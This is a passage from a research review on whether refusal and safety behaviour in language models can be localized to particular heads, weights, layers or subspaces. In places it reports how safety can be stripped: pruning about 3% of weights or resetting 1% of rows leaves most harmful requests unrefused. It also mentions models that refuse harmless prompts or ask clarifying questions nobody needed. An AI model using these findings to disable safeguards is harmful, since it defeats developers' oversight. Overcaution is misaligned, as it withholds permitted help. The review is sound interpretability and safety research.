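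At 4,300 of the places, the learned direction changed the output even though the full interchange showed no significant effect. Most of these changes were small, and the median was 4% of the way to the opposite answer. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the edit to match the effect of the full interchange instead of maximizing the probability of the new answer, most of the excess disappeared.

Completely dormant pathways may be rare in ordinary models. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that interventions often push activations outside their natural range, which can be harmless or can activate hidden pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted such pathways in models, and on one task 81 to 100% of the successful optimized edits worked mainly through them. But in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful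 interventions relied on units operating outside their normal range.

The edits to Wang and Veitch's random heads may therefore have worked by changing a signal in the residual stream that later layers already use to choose between true and false answers. An edit at almost any head can write to that stream. The experiment cannot show whether the edits used this existing signal or a new route. In either case, a successful edit is weak evidence of what the head does without the edit.

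### Which localization claims survive

The result shows that changing a behaviour by editing a part of the model does not prove that the behaviour belongs to that part. Comparing the edit with edits to random parts does not prove it either if the editing method happens to suit the chosen parts. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, found that steering random heads did not reproduce the gains from steering the chosen ones. But Wang and Veitch's simple edits had also worked better at their chosen heads than at random ones, and that difference disappeared once they optimized the edits.

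It is also wrong to claim that truthfulness can be controlled from only one set of heads. Watching those heads alone is not enough to monitor truthfulness either, because a change elsewhere can alter the answers. This doesn't undermine the narrower claim that a developer can steer the model at these heads.

The objection that an optimizer may have supplied a missing function does not apply to claims based on ablating or interchanging whole parts of a model. Those tests use no optimizer and depend on what the part computes in normal use. Removing an averaged refusal direction is one such test, but directions found by gradient descent are more exposed to the objection.

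Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, applied both kinds of test to the same heads. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, they selected 12 sets of 100 heads by how strongly the heads attended to the relevant part of a picture. When they steered the heads' attention towards one region, no set did better than random sets from the same layers. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, so a comparison with only one of them would have been nearly meaningless.

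Masking stops the heads from attending to the image at all. For two of the 12 sets, it lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12, a drop 17 to 19 standard deviations larger than the average for 250 random sets. The effects for the other ten were not significant after correction for multiple testing. Ablation of this kind can therefore confirm some localization claims and reject others when steering cannot tell them apart.

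Ablation can also show how concentrated a function is. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a task in which cutting a single attention connection removed 94% of the measured effect, and restoring the connection brought the effect back. In a closely related task, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect.

### When removing a part changes little

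Ablation can lead to the opposite error, because backup heads and other parts can compensate for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual sentences. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the correct answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less.

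In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer normally adds 10 points to the right answer's score, ablating it would lower the score by only about 3 points.

Some of the recovery occurs because a model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before producing its output. Removing part of the model usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated a head in the last attention layer of a small model, where rescaling was the only possible source of repair, and found this amplification on 91 to 100% of the tokens examined, depending on the type of ablation.

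*Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes at most 4.5% of the compensation it examined to rescaling. The study focused on one or two neurons that encode whether a model classifies a statement as true, and changed their signal in steps from its normal value to the value for the opposite classification. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switches on would do nothing at first and then respond sharply. Of those 68, 52 worked against the main neurons. On this account, self-repair occurs because components that already oppose the main neurons oppose them less as their signal is reduced.

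Features involved in refusal may behave differently. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Jie and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders on two open models and found redundant features that stay dormant unless earlier features are suppressed. Removing a dormant feature from the intact model would change nothing, so a researcher testing features one at a time would miss its role in refusal. The two findings may be compatible. A sparse autoencoder typically outputs zero for a feature until its signal passes a threshold, so a gradual change in the model could look like a feature switching on.

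The usual remedy is to remove the main parts first and then see which others respond. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tried this on GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified eight backup heads. Ranking the heads by single ablations scored 0.60 at picking out these eight, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much they grew after the main heads were removed scored 0.94.

### Clearly located and hard to steer

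Even a part that a model uses may be a poor place to change the model's behaviour. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* tested this on sign errors in mathematics. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B did every multiplication in a matrix calculation correctly but wrote one minus where it needed a plus, and arrived at 323 instead of 83. The researchers measured how strongly the residual stream at each layer favoured the sign the model went on to write. They then subtracted a "minus" direction at the late layers that contributed most to that sign.

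| Model | Determinant errors decided in the last quarter of the layers | Wrong minus signs flipped, determinants | Wrong minus signs flipped, integration by parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 54% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 81% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 76% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 97% | 3% | 4% |

The table combines the cases used to design the intervention with new ones. On the new cases alone, success ranged from 4% in Phi-4 to 93% in Llama, where the edit flipped 13 of 14 errors in integration by parts. A random direction of the same size flipped 1 of 923 signs, so the intervention did not work by generally disrupting the model.

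Phi-4 resisted steering because about 15 layers contributed to the sign and the model favoured it by a wide margin. Ablating the 15 layers with the largest contributions reduced that margin by only 1.34 logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities), from a median of 17.8. The decision was located only loosely in Phi-4, because the last quarter of its 40 layers is a broad region and the measure shows where a decision becomes readable rather than which layers the model needs. Ablation also did not reliably predict steering. Removing five leading layers together had a large effect in Llama but almost none in Mistral, which was nearly as easy to steer as Llama in integration by parts.

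A high success rate also didn't establish what the edited direction represented. When Llama calculated determinants, the edit that corrected wrong minus signs also flipped 131 of 138 correct ones, but it left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged. This showed that the direction represented the minus sign rather than the error. An edit that stops refusals could likewise act on something broader than refusal, and only tests on other behaviour would show whether it does.

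Permanent changes to the weights are even less predictable. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied five models that ask a clarifying question when the request is already clear. In each model, changing the activations along one direction at one layer turned 72 to 100% of the needless questions into actions. The researchers then fine-tuned only the layers around that point. This met their criteria consistently in one model, failed in three, and gave mixed results in the fifth. Fine-tuning all the layers on the same data passed in 9 of 10 runs on the four models where the local edit was unreliable, but failed in all three runs on the model where it worked. The researchers also wrote two rules in advance to predict which models would suit a local edit, and both were wrong.

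## Four methods for finding a safety region, tested on ten datasets

In 2024 and 2025, researchers published several methods for finding a safety region, each with evidence that the region affects how a model handles harmful requests. Li and colleagues tested four of these methods for convergent identifiability, the requirement that different sets of harmful questions lead to the same region. They found partial overlap between the regions from different question sets with three of the methods, and could not identify a region with the fourth.

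### How the methods score parts of a model

The finest-grained region is a set of single parameters. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, chose such sets with two scores from research on pruning, which makes networks smaller by deleting unimportant weights. The first score, SNIP, estimates how much the model's loss would change if a weight w became zero:

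SNIP score = |w · ∂L/∂w|

The loss L is the negative log-probability of a refusal, given a harmful request. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.04 scores 0.02, and its final score is the average over the dataset. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a weight that makes refusal less likely can score as high as one that makes it more likely.

The second score, Wanda, estimates the change in the immediate output of the weight's own matrix:

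Wanda score = |wᵢⱼ| · ‖xⱼ‖

Here xⱼ lists the weight's input values across the tokens in the refusals. The score does not depend on what later layers do with the output, so a large weight with a strong input ranks high regardless of how much it contributes to refusing. With either score, the region is the top few percent of weights in each matrix.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, scored whole rows and columns of the weight matrices. They call these neurons, a broader use of the word than the MLP neurons described earlier. Their method, which Li and colleagues call SafeNeuron, measures how far a layer's output h moves when the researchers switch off a neuron N:

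importance of N = ‖h without N − h‖

A neuron belongs to the region if its importance passes a threshold for every harmful question in the dataset. The definition involves no comparison with harmless questions, so a neuron that matters for every English sentence could also qualify.

NLSR looks for the region in the weights of a low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This cheap form of fine-tuning leaves the original weight matrix fixed and learns a correction BA, where B and A are narrow matrices with far fewer parameters. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, begin by exaggerating the effect of safety training. They take the LoRA weights W₀ from supervised fine-tuning and the safer weights Wₐ from preference training, and extrapolate beyond the second set:

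Wₑ = Wₐ + β(Wₐ − W₀), with β = 0.9

They then keep only the components of the result that most affect its outputs on safety data, and select the 20% of entries with the largest magnitude.

SafeLayer, the coarsest method, comes from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) and selects a run of consecutive layers. Its first stage compares the model's activations on pairs of questions. In the early layers, the activations for a harmless and a harmful question are about as similar as those for two harmless questions. The layers where these similarities diverge give a rough location. The second stage multiplies the weights in a candidate run by a constant and counts refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process?" It extends the run one layer at a time and places the end where the change in refusals is greatest.

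### The evidence for the original regions

Most of the early evidence came from removing a region and measuring what the model lost. Wei and colleagues first removed the weights with the highest safety scores from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. So they excluded from this set the weights that also scored high on ordinary instructions. When they removed only the rest of the set, less than 3% of all weights, the share of harmful requests that the model did not recognizably refuse rose from zero to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. They based their claim that safety depends on a sparse region of about 3% of the parameters on this result.

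Zhao and colleagues reported an even smaller region, with under 1% of the parameters. Switching it off in Llama-2-7B-Chat raised the average rate of harmful answers from 4.2% to 87.2% and lowered average accuracy on general knowledge and school mathematics from 36.5% to 34.8%. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised the rate of harmful answers only to 6.0%. This shows that the choice of neurons matters, but it is a weak test because most neurons have little effect on anything. A stronger test would have compared the region with neurons chosen for their importance to harmless questions.

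Yi and colleagues used their region to repair models instead. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-3-8B on a task dataset in which 5% of the examples were harmful, which brought its rate of harmful answers to 56.6%. Copying the selected entries back from the exaggerated safety weights lowered the rate to 20.4%. Copying back random entries lowered it to 46.1%, more than a quarter of the full improvement. They attribute this to safety-related entries that happened to be in the random selection. Random entries would also help if safety training had left useful changes in many places.

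Studies disagree on whether freezing a safety region protects a model during fine-tuning. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports that freezing the chosen layers preserved much of the model's safety. Wei and colleagues found little protection when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary instructions. After fine-tuning on 50 examples, the model failed to refuse 91% of harmful requests, whether they froze no weights or the 48% with the highest safety scores. Freezing 67% lowered this only to 85%. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, froze the published safety layers of four models during harmful fine-tuning and found no clear advantage over freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

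### Ten regions for each model

For each of SNIP, Wanda, SafeNeuron and NLSR, Li and colleagues used the dataset from the original study and nine more of the same size, sampled from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection covering many kinds of harm. Each dataset had 128 examples for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for SafeNeuron and 2,000 for NLSR. The models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had 7 to 13 billion parameters.

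Li and colleagues compared the ten resulting regions by intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index. IoU is the number of components that all ten regions share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It is 1 if the regions are identical and 0 if no component appears in all ten. They also ran each method on ordinary instructions to find a utility region, removed it from all ten safety regions, and recalculated the IoU.

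| Method | Component | IoU of ten regions | IoU after removing the utility region |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single parameter | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single parameter | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Row or column | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama-3-8B | LoRA weight | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| NLSR, Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA weight | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral-7B | LoRA weight | 0.01 | 0.001 |

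The ranges cover several models and, for SNIP and Wanda, several region sizes. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the IoU for SNIP rose from 0.29 when the region contained the top 1% of parameters to 0.42 when it contained the top 9%.

Wanda would select many of the same weights for every dataset even if those weights had no special connection to safety. One part of its formula is the size of the weight, which is the same for every dataset. The other part depends on the text of the refusals, which tend to be worded alike. Wanda's higher figures therefore don't necessarily mean that it is better at finding a safety region.

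The extreme result for NLSR in Mistral may partly reflect how LoRA stores a correction. Swapping two columns of B and the matching two rows of A moves entries within both matrices but leaves the product BA unchanged. Two training runs could therefore learn similar corrections and still produce regions with little overlap. This would not explain why the same method reached 0.39 and 0.45 in the other two models.

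### The layers that could not be found again

Li and colleagues reproduced the first stage of SafeLayer in four models of about 2 to 8 billion parameters. The activations for harmful and harmless questions diverged at about the same depth with all ten sets of harmful questions. This is good evidence that the models begin to distinguish the two kinds of question at that depth, but it does not show that refusal depends on the layers there.

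The second stage, which is supposed to settle the exact boundaries, failed. The original code for counting refusals was not available, so Li and colleagues used phrase matching and a GPT-4 judge, which agreed closely with a human rater. Neither method reproduced the published number of refusals for the unmodified Llama 2 model, possibly because the two teams counted refusals differently. That difference cannot explain why the boundary also varied when Li and colleagues applied the same judge to three sets of harmless questions. In Llama 2, the number of refusals peaked when the run of layers ended at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29, depending on the questions, and some sets produced more than one peak. In Phi-3, two of the three sets gave no usable boundary.

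### Parameters that also serve ordinary tasks

Removing the utility region lowered the IoU of the ten safety regions. For SNIP in Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a safety region of 1% and a utility region of 2%, it fell from 0.29 to 0.18. If the ten regions together contain 100 parameters and share 29 of them, removing only unshared parameters would raise the IoU. For it to fall to 0.18, at least 13 of the 29 shared parameters have to be removed, which leaves 16 out of 87. Nearly half of the parameters that SNIP selected every time were therefore also among the most important for ordinary instructions.

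The same calculation gives a much higher share for SafeNeuron. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, its IoU fell from 0.62 to 0.16, which requires removing at least 55 of every 62 shared neurons, or 88%. In the other three models, the minimum is 82 to 85%. Most of the neurons SafeNeuron found consistently were also important for harmless text, as expected from a definition that doesn't involve comparing harmful and harmless text.

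This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that switching off the safety neurons barely affected other abilities. But a high importance score only means that removing a neuron changes a layer's output, and a model may still answer multiple-choice questions correctly after such a change. Zhao and colleagues also found signs of the overlap. They tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat more robust by training only the safety neurons that were not needed for general text. When the model was then fine-tuned on mathematics, it gave harmful answers 26% of the time, compared with 41% without this preparation. They attribute the remaining failures to a shortage of safety neurons that serve no other purpose.

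Wei and colleagues compared the top 5% of weights for safety with the top 5% for ordinary instructions and found more overlap in attention layers than in MLP layers. In the same model, 77% of the safety neurons that Zhao and colleagues found were in attention layers, so their safety region was concentrated where safety and ordinary tasks are harder to separate.

### What an overlap of 0.3 means

The overlaps are well below 1, which Li and colleagues take as the ideal value, but far above chance. Two random subsets of 1% of the parameters share 0.01% of all parameters and together cover 1.99%, so their expected IoU is about 0.005. For ten random subsets it is practically zero. Beating chance is easy for SNIP and Wanda, because both scores include the size of a weight, which favours the same weights in every run. Still, the methods clearly detect something that stays the same across datasets.

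The IoU of ten regions can also be low even when each run is accurate. Suppose a true safety region exists, and each run independently finds 90% of it and selects nothing else. Two such runs would have an IoU of about 0.82 (0.81/0.99). With ten runs, the chance that all of them find a given parameter is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, while nearly every parameter in the region is found at least once, so the IoU would be only about 0.35.

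SNIP and Wanda would score lower than this at the same accuracy, because they always select a fixed share of the parameters. If the true region is exactly that size, a run that misses 10% of it must select wrong parameters instead. When those differ from run to run, the union doubles and the IoU drops to about 0.17. On these assumptions, SNIP's IoU of 0.29 would mean that each run finds 93% of the region, and Wanda's 0.57 that each finds 97%. The calculation is generous because it assumes that the region exists, but it shows that the reported values alone cannot rule out a safety region.

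Random errors do not explain the whole pattern, however. If every run missed a random 10% of the region, adding a tenth dataset would lower the IoU by about 10% whichever dataset came last. Li and colleagues tried two orders with SafeNeuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after removing the utility region. The IoU fell by 3.3% when the last dataset added was one of the nine from PKU-SafeRLHF, and by 23.7% when it was the original dataset, which came from a different source and differed slightly in content. The region evidently depends on where the questions come from. Since nine of the ten datasets had the same source, a more varied collection might have produced even lower values.

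Yi and colleagues compared SNIP, Wanda and their own score on the same data and found an overlap above 0.6 in every layer they examined, which they regard as support for the selected neurons. But each region in that comparison contained about 30% of the candidates, so two random selections would share about 0.3 of their members. Agreement between methods on one dataset also doesn't show that they would select the same parameters on another.

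### One kind of harm at a time

Li and colleagues tested how much the topic matters by building datasets that each covered a single category. For SNIP and Wanda, they used five categories: cybercrime, drugs, national security, human trafficking and violence. They measured how similar in meaning the questions in each pair of datasets were, and correlated this with the overlap between the two resulting regions. The correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.77, so similar topics tended to produce similar regions. However, five datasets make only ten pairs, and the correlation for SNIP in Llama-2-7B-Chat was not statistically significant. For SafeNeuron, with 12 categories, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

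The safety region also appears to depend on the language of the question. Zhao and colleagues ran their method on harmful questions in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, and the regions for any two languages typically shared less than 30% of their neurons. They conclude that each language has its own safety neurons, which would fit earlier findings that safety training in English transfers poorly to other languages. But a method that selects neurons important for processing a harmful question will also select neurons that process the language it is written in.

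Given these results, a developer who runs any of the methods on a single dataset cannot rely on the output as a list of weights to freeze, since another reasonable dataset would have given a noticeably different list. The results do not settle whether a stable region exists. Different requests may rely on different parameters, leaving no stable region, or there may be one that the current scores detect with too much noise and mix with general language processing. Li and colleagues also consider that the region may have no precise boundary, which would make any cut-off at 1% or 3% arbitrary.

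Comparing lists of parameters can't show which of these possibilities is correct, because regions with different members may still serve the same function, as Siu and colleagues' sets of components did. A more direct test would measure how much refusals of questions about violence depend on the region found with questions about drugs. If they depend on it as much as refusals about drugs do, the difference between the two lists matters little. If they depend on it less, the method has found something specific to the topic. Li and colleagues leave the relation between overlap and safety behaviour to future research.

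## Whether safety training leaves a separable change in the weights

The four methods in the previous section look for safety-related weights inside a finished model. Researchers who also have the base model can subtract its weights from those of the aligned version, which has had assistant and safety training, to study what the training changed. Two studies of this difference reached conclusions that seem opposed. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, found no directions in the change that served safety alone. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied aligned weights into unaligned models and found that the MLP weights transferred most of the refusals, and that layers 8 to 11 were the block with the strongest effect.

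### The change as a set of directions

For each weight matrix, Ponkshe and colleagues computed the alignment update

Δ_A = W_aligned − W_base

and broke it down by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

Δ_A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part of the sum responds to one direction v in the matrix's input and writes along one direction u in its output. Its singular value σ gives its strength, and the parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. The first k output directions form the candidate safety subspace. Several defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that such a subspace mainly encodes safety.

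To test that assumption, the researchers fine-tuned the aligned model further, which gave a second update, Δ_T. They then split this update in two:

part inside the subspace = U_k U_kᵀ Δ_T
part outside the subspace = Δ_T − U_k U_kᵀ Δ_T

The columns of U_k are the directions u₁ to u_k. If the alignment update writes only along the first of two axes and fine-tuning adds the vector (3, 4), the part inside the subspace is (3, 0) and the part outside is (0, 4). The part inside has 9/25, or 36%, of the vector's squared length, which Ponkshe and colleagues call the energy kept.

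### Mathematics and harm along the same directions

Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of each of five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy on 20,000 mathematics problems and the other on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. They tested the first copy on school mathematics. GPT-4o-mini rated the second copy's answers to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

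They then added to the aligned model only the part of each update that lay inside the subspace. One control used k directions drawn at random from the full decomposition of the alignment update, and another used directions from a random matrix. The energy kept rose in proportion to k for both the harmful and the mathematics updates, and for all three kinds of subspace. If the top directions were specific to safety, the harmful update should have had more of its energy there than the mathematics update.

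The top directions affected behaviour more than random ones. The table shows the scores when the researchers kept a quarter of the directions. The first control is labelled "Random".

| Model | Mathematics, before → after full fine-tuning | Top quarter | Random quarter | Harmfulness, before → after full fine-tuning | Top quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
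| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions amplify useful and harmful learning equally, and are simply those in which changing the weights has a large effect. The two smallest models fit this description well. In the other three, the top directions preserved clearly more of the increase in harmfulness than random directions did, but their advantage in mathematics was 0.01 or less. In Llama 2 7B, they preserved 36% of the increase in harmfulness and 40% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 10% and 30% for random directions. Fine-tuning improved mathematics by only 0.07 to 0.11 in these three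 models, which left little room for a difference. Still, the directions may be partly specific to safety, which would make sense if harmful fine-tuning partly reverses the alignment update.

In a more practical test, the researchers fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples. A developer would want to keep the mathematics and filter out the harm, so they removed the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. In Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning on the mixture raised mathematics accuracy from 0.20 to 0.30 and the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.08. Removing half of the directions lowered these to 0.25 and 2.15, which eliminated half of the gain in mathematics and about two thirds of the added harm.

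Removing random directions gave an equally good trade-off between accuracy and harmfulness, with accuracies of 0.25 and 0.26 and harmfulness scores of 2.15 and 2.09 for the two controls. The model became less harmful because the update was smaller, regardless of which directions were removed.

The researchers checked two other explanations in the smaller Qwen models: that the projections had made the models incoherent, or had made them refuse everything. Neither explanation fit, because general knowledge scores stayed within about one point across all the projections and refusals of harmless prompts stayed at 3 to 6%. Projecting one layer at a time in Qwen 2.5 1.5B did not separate safety from learning in any of the ten layers tested.

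### How far the updates overlap

The top directions of the alignment update might simply be the wrong place to look. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the main directions of the three updates with one another. For two subspaces with k₁ and k₂ dimensions, their measure is

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 when the smaller subspace lies entirely within the larger and 0 when the two are at right angles. Two planes that share one line and are otherwise at right angles score 0.5. In a space with 100 dimensions, two random planes would score 0.02 on average.

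If there were a safety subspace, the alignment update and the harmful update should both use it, since one strengthens safety and the other weakens it. Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the most similar pair in any layer of any model. The strongest overlap was between the harmful and mathematics updates.

Some of the similarity between the harmful and mathematics updates may reflect how the researchers trained the models rather than what the models learned. Both updates came from short runs that started from the same aligned model and used the same settings, while the alignment update came from the developer's own, much longer training.

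They also safety-trained the base models themselves, using only safe answers, and the mathematics update then overlapped most with the safety update. But this training only lowered Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the developer's aligned version scores 1.74. A subspace taken from such a weakly trained model is a poor candidate for where safety is stored. Safety training Llama 3.2 1B on pairs of better and worse answers gave the same pattern of results.

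The overlap matters for fine-tuning on harmless data. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves that if safety depended on a small, fixed subspace and fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction, the two would be exponentially unlikely to overlap much. The theorem also assumes that safety degrades quadratically near the aligned weights. Ponkshe and colleagues' measurements show that real updates are not random in this sense, because even mathematics training shares directions with alignment.

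The same overlap measure, applied to activations, did not reliably distinguish harmful prompts from mathematics prompts. This result is compatible with the refusal direction. If harmful prompts all had a value of +1 along some line and harmless ones a value of −1, both groups would span the same subspace, yet a probe could separate them perfectly. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along one direction can control refusal in a given model, but they dispute the stronger claim that safety has a stable subspace of its own, which someone could edit without affecting other abilities.

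The evidence covers only linear subspaces in five models of at most 7 billion parameters, with mathematics as the main useful skill tested. A curved region, or a set of directions the researchers did not try, could still separate safety from the models' other behavior.

### Copying aligned weights into an unaligned model

Zong and colleagues asked which of the changed weights are enough to make an unaligned model refuse. They built hybrids by replacing some of the unaligned model's weights with weights from an aligned model of the same architecture. The first pair was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and RealSafe-R1-7B, a version of it with further safety training on about 15,000 examples. The second was the base model Llama-3.1-8B and saferlhf_ultra_sft, which its developer trained from the Instruct version of Llama. The difference between the models in the second pair therefore includes ordinary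 assistant training as well as safety training.

Three benchmarks supplied harmful requests: TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench. The first two also contain harmless counterparts, and a fourth, OR-Bench, consists of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. From each set of harmful requests, the researchers kept 30 that the aligned model refused and the unaligned one answered. Here are the hybrids' refusals out of 30:

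| Weights copied | RealSafe pair: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench | Llama pair: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| First half of the layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In all six comparisons, MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights, which restored none in two of them. The lowest ratio was 27 to 10, on AdvBench with the RealSafe pair. In a larger test of that pair, with 100 harmful requests, the MLP weights produced 61 refusals and the attention weights produced 8.

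MLPs also have about four times as many weights as attention in the Llama architecture and about seven times as many in Qwen. Copying them therefore transfers far more of the aligned model, and Zong and colleagues did not compare equal numbers of weights. Their result shows that the MLP changes matter more in total, but not that each changed MLP weight matters more.

The transplant evidence also concerns only what training changed. Other studies suggest that attention is important for refusal. Siu and colleagues found that attention made the largest individual contributions to the refusal direction. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that, in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, a direction estimated at the attention output worked as a defence, while one estimated in the residual stream did not. These findings are compatible with the transplants because each hybrid still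 has the unaligned model's attention heads. Those heads may already pass on the information that a request is harmful, in which case safety training would mainly need to change what later MLPs do with it.

### Layers 8 to 11 and the effect of combining blocks

To narrow down the location, Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and copied one block at a time. In the RealSafe pair, copying layers 8 to 11 produced 7 refusals on TwinPrompt, 3 on SGXSTest and 10 on AdvBench. This block again produced the most refusals in the larger test, 13 out of 100, but layers 20 to 23 produced nearly as many, with 11. In the Llama pair, no block produced more than 2 refusals out of 30.

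The researchers then added blocks step by step, each time choosing the one that brought the most additional refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, but two of the searches began with a tie, which weakens this evidence. On SGXSTest, five blocks of the RealSafe model had 3 refusals each, and all eight blocks of the Llama model had none, so a secondary count of other safe answers decided the order. The results for half the layers were also inconsistent. In the Llama pair, the first half of the network produced nearly all the refusals, but in the larger test of the RealSafe pair, the second half produced 44 refusals and the first half, which contains layers 8 to 11, produced only 24.

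The blocks' effects were not additive. In the Llama pair, the blocks produced 3 refusals in total on TwinPrompt when tested one at a time and 21 when combined, so most refusals needed several blocks at once. In the RealSafe pair, the single blocks produced 47 refusals in total on 30 AdvBench requests. For some requests, more than one block must have produced a refusal on its own, which suggests that the blocks are partly redundant.

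Adding a block sometimes reduced the number of refusals. On TwinPrompt, the RealSafe hybrid refused 24 requests with six blocks and 19 with all seven. Five of the six searches included such a drop, and Zong and colleagues conclude that some blocks interfere with one another. With so few prompts, though, no single drop is large enough to rule out chance. The search also exaggerates the highest counts, because it picks the best of several noisy results at every step except the last, where only one block remains.

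The OR-Bench results show roughly how large the noise is. Zong and colleagues tested the three orders in which the searches had added the RealSafe blocks. All three orders produce the same model once all seven blocks are in place, yet that model reportedly refused 3, 3 and 6 of 30 harmless prompts. The counts can differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. The gap between MLP and attention weights is far too large to be noise of this kind, but many of the differences between blocks could be.

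### Enough to carry refusal, but not reserved for it

Both studies can be right because they tested different properties. A set of weights is sufficient for refusal if copying it into another model makes that model refuse. It is exclusive to refusal if it does little else. Suppose a base model refuses none of 100 harmful requests and solves 40 of 100 mathematics problems, while its aligned version refuses 90 and solves 60. Copying the aligned model's MLP weights into the base model brings it to 80 refusals and 58 solved problems. Those weights are nearly sufficient for refusal, but they also carry nearly all the improvement in mathematics. Researchers who counted only refusals would report that they had located safety, while those who also tested mathematics would find that they had not separated safety from mathematical ability.

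Zong and colleagues measured refusals but not mathematics or general knowledge, so their results cannot show whether the MLP weights affect only safety. The weights were not specific to harmful requests either, since in the larger test the hybrid with all the aligned MLP weights refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the attention hybrid. The researchers chose these prompts because the aligned model refused them, so the rate for ordinary harmless prompts would be lower.

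They also did not try the reverse transplant, from the unaligned model into the aligned one, which would show whether refusal needs the changed weights. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) ran a finer version of this test. They ranked the rows of the weight matrices in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by their influence on refusal and reset the top 1% of the weights to their base-model values. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests not used for the ranking, the model's harmfulness score rose from 27.1 to 99.3 out of 100. Its accuracy went from 81.0 to 79.5% on school mathematics and from 69.1 to 69.5% on general knowledge, and its score for following precise instructions fell from 74.7 to 71.7%.

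This is the strongest evidence against Ponkshe and colleagues' general conclusion that safety is not linearly separable. Restoring selected rows is itself a linear projection of the alignment update, and here it removed refusal with little loss in three other abilities. Ponkshe and colleagues selected directions by the size of the change, whereas Arora and colleagues searched for rows by their effect on behaviour. Large changes to the weights evidently serve many purposes at once, but a small part of the update can matter much more for refusal than for mathematics.

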